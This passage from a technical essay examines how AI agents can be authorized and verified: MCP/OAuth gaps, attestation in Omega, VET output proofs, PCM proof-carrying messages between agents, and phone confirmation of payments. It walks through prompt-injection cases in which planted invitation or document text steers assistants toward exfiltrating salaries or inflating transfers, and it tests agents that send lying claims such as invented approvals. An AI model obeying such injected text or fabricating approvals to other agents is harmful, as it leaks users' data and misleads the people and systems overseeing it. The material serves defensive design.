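- **Integrity of the agent's identity.** Hundreds of copies of an agent can share one credential, and the credential stays valid if hostile text takes control of one of them.
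- **Oversight.** Organisations often can't see what their agents do. If they block all unregistered agents, employees may move their work to places where nobody is watching.
- **Cost.** Researchers haven't established what it would cost to verify large numbers of agents on every call.

The gap in repeated delegation most affects a tool's ability to check its caller. Each agent should pass on less authority than it received, but a tool can't confirm this unless the token records every step and all the companies describe permissions in the same terms. For example, `payroll:read` may cover a single record at one company and the whole firm at another.

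Otsuka and colleagues also list six weaknesses in MCP's authorization. Two are that an agent logged in to a server can use every tool on it and can see tools it doesn't need. People often build servers this way, but MCP doesn't make them. A server can require a different scope for each operation and show each caller a shorter list of tools. Three more are that tools share the server's privileges, that a break-in exposes all of these privileges at once, and that the records of what happened are scattered over several logs. The sixth, which is harder to fix with better code, is that a tool call contains no verifiable link to the request or consent that led to it. Ben's token shows that he approved the assistant's access to payroll data, perhaps weeks ago, but it doesn't show what he typed this morning.

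### Seven requirements and a traced refusal

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements for authorizing an agent's actions. They rated how far three designs meet those requirements, based on published documentation. This table shows the requirements and the ratings for MCP with OAuth inside one organisation.

| Requirement | What it means for a payroll call | Rating for MCP with OAuth |
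|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The server can trace the call to a verified person through every program in between | Partial |
| Explicit delegation | A machine-readable record states what the person allowed | Substantial |
| Narrowing | No program passes on more authority than it received | None |
| Limits on accumulation | A limit covers everything the agent learns during a task, not only each call | None |
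| Time limits | The authority ends when the task does, or when the person cancels it | Substantial |
| Runtime enforcement | A control outside the model can block each call | Substantial |
| Reliable records | Logs resist tampering and name the person responsible | Partial |

The rating for attributability seems too low for a simple call. Surapani and colleagues chose it because, they say, the token doesn't carry the human's identity. But when a user logs in, the token normally does, as MCP's March 2025 rules already described. Their point holds for the services behind the tool server and for calls between agents.

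None of the reviewed mechanisms fully handles accumulation, where a caller combines permitted answers to work out something it isn't entitled to know. Suppose an agent may read a team's average salary but not individual ones. It learns that four people earn £40,000 on average, and that the average is £41,000 after Ben joins. It can then work out that Ben earns 5 × £41,000 − 4 × £40,000 = £45,000. A server that judges requests one at a time would allow both, because each is permitted on its own.

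Surapani and colleagues also trace one imagined attack through a design that meets their requirements:

1. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The system records that the assistant may read this week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant reads the calendar, which is within that limit.
3. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The system labels all text from invitations as untrusted.
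4. The model proposes a call to the HR service for the salary. The system refuses, because the task covers only the calendar and the call's inputs came from untrusted text.
5. The model proposes an email to the outside address. The system refuses again, because the user didn't delegate sending anything.
6. The system writes both refusals to a log that would reveal any tampering, and links them to the user's session.
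7. The user sees what the system blocked and why, and can confirm the refusal, narrow the permission or allow the action once.

The system compares each call with the task, so it doesn't have to recognise the invitation as an attack, and disguising the wording doesn't help the attacker. After a refusal, the user gets a specific question, which is easier to judge than a general request for permission.

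The difficult first step is turning "summarise this week's meetings" into a precise limit, which Surapani and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. If the language model does this, the system still relies on the model's judgement, though the model hasn't yet read the hostile invitation. For a vaguer task, such as "deal with my inbox", almost any limit would be too tight or too loose.

The outcome also depends on where the check runs. The email service receives a valid token and an outside address, but nothing showing that the request came from an invitation, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. A check in the program that runs the agent can trace the text to the invitation, but a call that bypasses that program also bypasses the check. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking in both places.

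### What a valid token can't show

For example, a user named Carla might be allowed to read every salary in her firm. She opens a document containing hidden text that leads her assistant to call `get_salary` for all two hundred employees. All six checks succeed because her token is genuine and she is entitled to each record, but the payroll server cannot establish whether she asked for the data.

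A cryptographic signature proves that someone with a certain key approved something, and Carla did approve the assistant's access. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the gap between approval and intent "cannot be solved by more cryptography". They suggest involving a person in the most important actions, or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction. Otsuka and colleagues similarly suspect that technical checks may never be able to verify intent.

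Narrower permissions reduce the harm. An OAuth extension, RFC 9396, lets a token describe a specific transaction instead of a general scope like `payroll:read`. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The token could allow one payment of up to $1,500 for that destination and date. An attacker who steered the agent couldn't use this token to buy a laptop or a flight to Paris. But if the cheapest flight costs $847 and the agent books one for $1,400, the payment is within every limit, and the payment service has no reason to refuse it.

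## What can still be guaranteed when the host is hostile?

A payment service can enforce a $1,500 limit without the host's help, but a valid token doesn't show whether the host is still running the program the user installed. Evidence that it is has to come from something the attacker doesn't control, such as a chip, another company's computer or the user's phone.

### Code sent to run on a stranger's computer

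Researchers studied a version of this problem in the 1990s while designing mobile agents, programs that moved between computers to do a job such as collecting prices from several airlines. In that literature, a "host" is any computer that runs the visiting program. In *Security for Mobile Agents*, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup warned that such a program passes through computers that deserve different degrees of trust, and that its stored data can change along the way. For instance, one airline's computer could delete a rival's cheaper quote.

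A sandbox can protect a computer from a visiting program. Protecting the program from the computer is harder, because the computer carries out every instruction and can read all the program's memory. In their survey of mobile-agent security, Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle wrote that untrusted hosts appear to be the most difficult problem.

Many people believed that only tamper-resistant hardware could hide a program's workings from the computer running it. In 1998, cryptographers found an exception for programs that calculate polynomials. Suppose the program's secret formula is 3x + 5, and the remote computer supplies x. The owner encrypts the 3 and the 5 with a scheme in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum, so that E(a) · E(b) = E(a + b). The remote computer can then work out

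E(3)ˣ · E(5) = E(3x + 5)

without learning either number. It returns the result, which only the owner can decrypt. The same work described how a program might sign its output without giving the computer a signing key it could misuse, and other researchers later built a version of this with RSA, a standard encryption method.

The method keeps the formula secret, but the remote computer can still lie about x, try many values of x or refuse to run the program. The computer also can't read the answer, so the method doesn't suit a desktop assistant, which has to act on its results and show them to the user. Cryptographers later argued that for the computer to receive any output, the program's owner must trust a third party at least a little, and current approaches all rely on such a party.

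### Proving which software a cloud computer loaded

With hardware attestation, that third party is the maker of the chip that certifies the software. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) uses attestation in Omega, a system that runs many agents on a rented cloud machine. The assumed attacker controls the cloud company's systems, including the operating system, the storage, the network and the software that divides each machine among customers. The attacker can therefore read or change any unprotected memory and replay old messages.

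Omega runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a part of the computer whose memory the processor encrypts. It connects to an Nvidia graphics chip with similar protection, which runs the model. A user can check the system before sending it anything private:

1. Before the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the first program that will run there. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
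2. The first program checks the next one's fingerprint against an expected value before loading it. These checks continue up to the software that manages the agents.
3. The user sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the first program's fingerprint, a fingerprint of the graphics chip's own report, and a fingerprint of a new public key. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
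4. The user checks the signature and the fingerprints, then uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection that the cloud company can't read.
5. After each task, Omega returns a report that links the result to the request, the user's rules, the agent's code and the model.

Bodea and colleagues used a proof-checking program to show that a result passing these checks came from a genuine copy of Omega. The proof assumes that the chips' reports are sound, so users still have to trust the chip makers, AMD and Nvidia. They also have to trust Omega's management software and whoever publishes the expected fingerprints. The threat model excludes physical attacks, attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and attempts to shut the service down. Excluding physical attacks leaves a large gap, since a cloud company has physical access to its own machines.

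Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of these results. Checking each task's input and output added about 0.2 seconds. In a test on simulated websites, each step of a task took 7% longer on average than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, which are lighter but isolate programs less strongly. Neither figure includes the time spent computing fingerprints.

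The prototype was also incomplete. It lacked the checked start-up in steps 1 and 2 and the hardware barrier that should separate the agents from the management software. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes, but nobody has measured the complete design.

### Genuine software can still do the wrong thing

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is safe. The vulnerable versions of mcp-remote, the connecting program that let malicious servers run commands on users' computers, would have passed attestation because they were exactly what their developer had published. Omega takes a program's fingerprint when it loads the program, so a later attack on the running copy may leave the fingerprint unchanged. Bodea and colleagues assume software keeps behaving as it did when checked, and don't try to defend against a later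 takeover.

Prompt injection doesn't change the fingerprint either, because the hostile text is in the model's input and the model's own files stay the same. Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Without restrictions on the model's tool calls, the hostile text led to a malicious call in 98% of cases. Attestation would have correctly confirmed each time that the expected model was running.

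Omega therefore also checks every tool call against rules that the agent can't change. With these rules on, none of the attacks succeeded, but the researchers wrote the rules with the attacks in mind. In one test, the user asked the agent to send $125 to a seller, and hostile text contained an instruction to increase the amount by $1,000. The rule for transfers was to ask the user, so stopping the attack depended on the user noticing the change.

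Attesting a cloud agent also proves nothing about the user's laptop. An attacker who controls the laptop could request a payment in the user's name, and the unaltered agent would carry it out.

### Checking an agent's output when its operator may be lying

Suppose a fund advertises that an AI agent chooses its trades. Investors may want to know that the trades came from the agent and not from its operator. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the operator as an attacker who can swap the model, change its inputs, invent outputs or hide unwelcome ones.

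The VET method starts with an identity document that lists the agent's model and tools, along with a way to check the output of each. The agent's identity is the hash of this document, so it changes if the operator declares a different model.

Many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers. For these, VET can use a Web Proof, which works like this:

1. The operator's program connects to the model company's server with the help of a notary, a separate service. The program and the notary each hold part of the secret needed for the encrypted connection, so the operator can't invent a reply and the notary can't read one.
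2. The model company's server answers as usual, with no change to its software.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which prevents the operator from altering it later.
4. The operator shows an investor the relevant parts of the exchange and can hide secrets, such as the key used to pay for the model.
5. The investor checks the notary's signature, checks that the request has the form laid down in the identity document, and compares the trade with the model's reply.

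An investor still has to trust the notary and the model company. Other kinds of proof suit other parts of an agent. The table gives Grigor and colleagues' rough estimates of how long each takes compared with running the same step without a proof.

| Proof method | Where it fits | Who or what must be honest or sound | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Proof | Models and tools on other companies' servers | The notary and the company called | 2 to 5 times |
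| Relay in protected hardware | The same, but the relay sees the unencrypted data | The chip maker, the relay's software and the company called | About the same |
| Running the step in protected hardware | Models and tools the operator runs | The chip maker and the protected software | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Several parties repeating the step | Small programs that always give the same answer | Most of the parties | One full run for each party |
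| Cryptographic proof of the calculation | Very small models and tools | The cryptography | 100 to 10,000 times |

Calls with a Web Proof take longer as a conversation grows, because each request sends the whole conversation again. At the start of a conversation, they took less than three times as long as direct calls, which Grigor and colleagues describe as typical. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.8 seconds and the first call with a Web Proof took 2.5 seconds. By the 32nd message, a call with a Web Proof took 6.6 seconds, and for four of the five models tested, such calls took more than three times as long as direct calls. Summarising the older messages would shorten the delay.

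An agent may combine several kinds of proof. Let W(m) be the set of attackers that the proof for the model withstands, and W(t₁), W(t₂) and so on the sets for its tools. The proof for the whole agent withstands only

W(m) ∩ W(t₁) ∩ W(t₂) ∩ …

An attacker who can forge any one part can forge the whole. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that fetches market data through a relay in protected hardware and uses Web Proofs to authenticate the decisions it gets from Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker who broke the hardware protection could feed the agent false prices, even if the notary was honest and the model's replies were genuine. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, or 4.2 seconds if the model's replies also went through the relay. The difference hardly matters for an agent that trades only occasionally.

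Even with sound proofs, the operator can choose which outputs to show. They could ask the model for ten decisions and publish only the one they like, with a valid proof attached. They could also reuse an old proof, because VET has no built-in way to prove that an output is recent. Grigor and colleagues accept both limits. They describe VET as a step towards agents independent of their operators, which would also require preventing operators from suppressing or delaying outputs.

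### Checking what another agent says it did

When one agent passes work to another, the second agent usually has only the first one's account of what happened. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives an example in which a support agent asks a payments agent to refund $120 on order 81 and says that a manager, Alice, approved it. The support agent may be steered or compromised, and its signature on the message wouldn't help, since it could sign a false claim too.

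PCM stands for Proof-Carrying Messages. In this design, the support agent holds no signing key, and a separate service called the signer keeps the records:

1. The support agent sends each tool call to the signer, which adds it to a log that the agent can't edit.
2. For calls that matter, another program runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer. If the support agent runs a tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
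3. When the support agent writes its message, it attaches the log records that back up each claim, and the signer signs the whole message.
4. The payments agent checks the signature, confirms that the records are in the log and compares them with the claims. It labels each claim proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the support agent's own report is never labelled proven.

The payments agent can confirm that a record is in the log without having a copy of the log. For a log with n records, it needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, or 20 for a million records. The checks take about a millisecond.

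PCM also limits what the support agent may request. Alice might approve refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for the next hour. If she lets the support agent pass this permission to another agent, the support agent can narrow it but not widen it. An attacker who controls the support agent could still request a $200 refund on that order within the hour, whether or not the customer deserves one. Permissions can't be withdrawn early in this version, so Ghosh limits the first permission in a chain to 24 hours.

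Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies, such as invented approvals or altered records. PCM accepted 10 of the lies (1.4%), labelled 76 unproven and rejected the rest. In all 10, the evidence was genuine but out of date. In five of them, the sender cited a passing software test, although the test had since failed after someone changed the code. PCM also wrongly rejected two of the 83 honest messages because it treated a "page not found" reply as if the agent had never reached the website.

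For comparison, a receiver that used the Agent2Agent protocol without extra checks accepted all 712 lies. Ghosh's models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712 of them. Those protocols aren't designed to verify claims about tests or files, so the comparison shows that PCM does a different job, not that the others are badly designed.

PCM would probably do worse than 1.4% against new kinds of lies. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, and fixed PCM after an earlier round in which it accepted 23 of 687. In six of those 23, the sender supported a request with an approval for something smaller or different, such as using Alice's approval of a $5 refund to request $50. Receivers were supposed to compare the approval with the request themselves. The current version can do this for them, and a receiver can require the check.

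PCM moves trust from the agent to the signer and to the programs that report results. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, permissions and log records. If the signer runs under the same account as the agent, an attacker who takes over that account may get the key, so Ghosh recommends running the signer under another account or on another machine.

### Asking the user on another device

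A user's approval is useful only if they saw the real terms, which a compromised host could have hidden. To avoid this problem, the service behind an agent's tool can ask the user to confirm the terms on their phone, as many banks do for transfers.

Suppose an attacker controls the bookkeeper's desktop assistant. The assistant displays "Pay Harlow Ltd £400?" and the bookkeeper agrees. It then calls `pay_invoice` with £1,900 and the attacker's account number. The token is genuine and the amount is below the £2,000 daily limit. This time the payment also needs confirmation outside the host:

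1. The payment service stores the request but doesn't pay yet.
2. It contacts the bookkeeper's phone directly, without going through the assistant. The phone displays "Pay £1,900 to R. Voss, account ending 9902?"
3. The bookkeeper expected to pay £400 to Harlow Ltd, so they refuse, and the service cancels the request.

If the bookkeeper had agreed, the phone would have used a key stored on it to sign a record like this:

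```json
{"request": "pay-83c1",
 "amount": "GBP 1900.00",
 "account": "ending 9902",
 "decision": "approve"}
```

A real record would contain the full account number. The service pays only if the signed amount and account match the stored request, and it accepts each approval only once. The attacker therefore can't get approval for a small payment and use it for a larger one, which Ghosh found was possible in the earlier version of PCM.

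The details on the phone have to come from the service. If the service displayed a recipient's name supplied by the host, the attacker could send "Harlow Ltd" with their own account number. The service should look up the name registered for the account and show it with the account number. It should also ignore any explanation written by the model, since the attacker may control that text.

A six-digit code that the bookkeeper reads from the phone and types into the assistant offers less protection. If the code proves only that the bookkeeper has the phone, the compromised host can use it to approve a different payment. To prevent this, the service has to tie the code to one amount and one account, and the phone has to display both next to the code.

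The bookkeeper must also have registered the phone without relying on the host. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the host could register their own phone and approve every payment. For the same reason, replacing a lost phone should require more than a login from the desktop.

Under this arrangement, the firm still has to trust the payment service, the phone and the bookkeeper's attention. The bookkeeper's attention may be the weakest of these, given how few testers refused the planted command in Anthropic's experiment. A prompt about money on a separate device may get more attention, but a bookkeeper who confirms fifty payments a day could easily approve one without reading it. The service could ask for confirmation only for large payments and new recipients. An attacker could then still pay approved suppliers too much or too early, but couldn't send money to a new account without triggering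 a prompt.

Careful reading won't help if the bookkeeper has the wrong information. If a forged email has convinced them that Harlow Ltd now has an account ending in 9902, the phone will display the number they expect. They would have to check the change with Harlow Ltd, using a phone number they already had.

An attacker who controls both devices can send the payment request from one and approve it on the other. A single attack may be enough if the assistant and the confirmation app run on the same phone, or if the phone accepts commands from the desktop. A dedicated device with a small screen and no other software is harder to take over, but it costs money and people have to carry it. For the largest payments, the firm could require approval from a second person on that person's own device. The attacker would then have to deceive each person or take over that person's device.

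Confirmation is also much less practical for reading data than for making payments. An assistant may open hundreds of invoices in a day, and nobody will approve each one on a phone. Once a compromised host has received an invoice, no later check can undo the disclosure. The payment service can refuse to send money, but only limits on what the host can request will keep the other records from the attacker.
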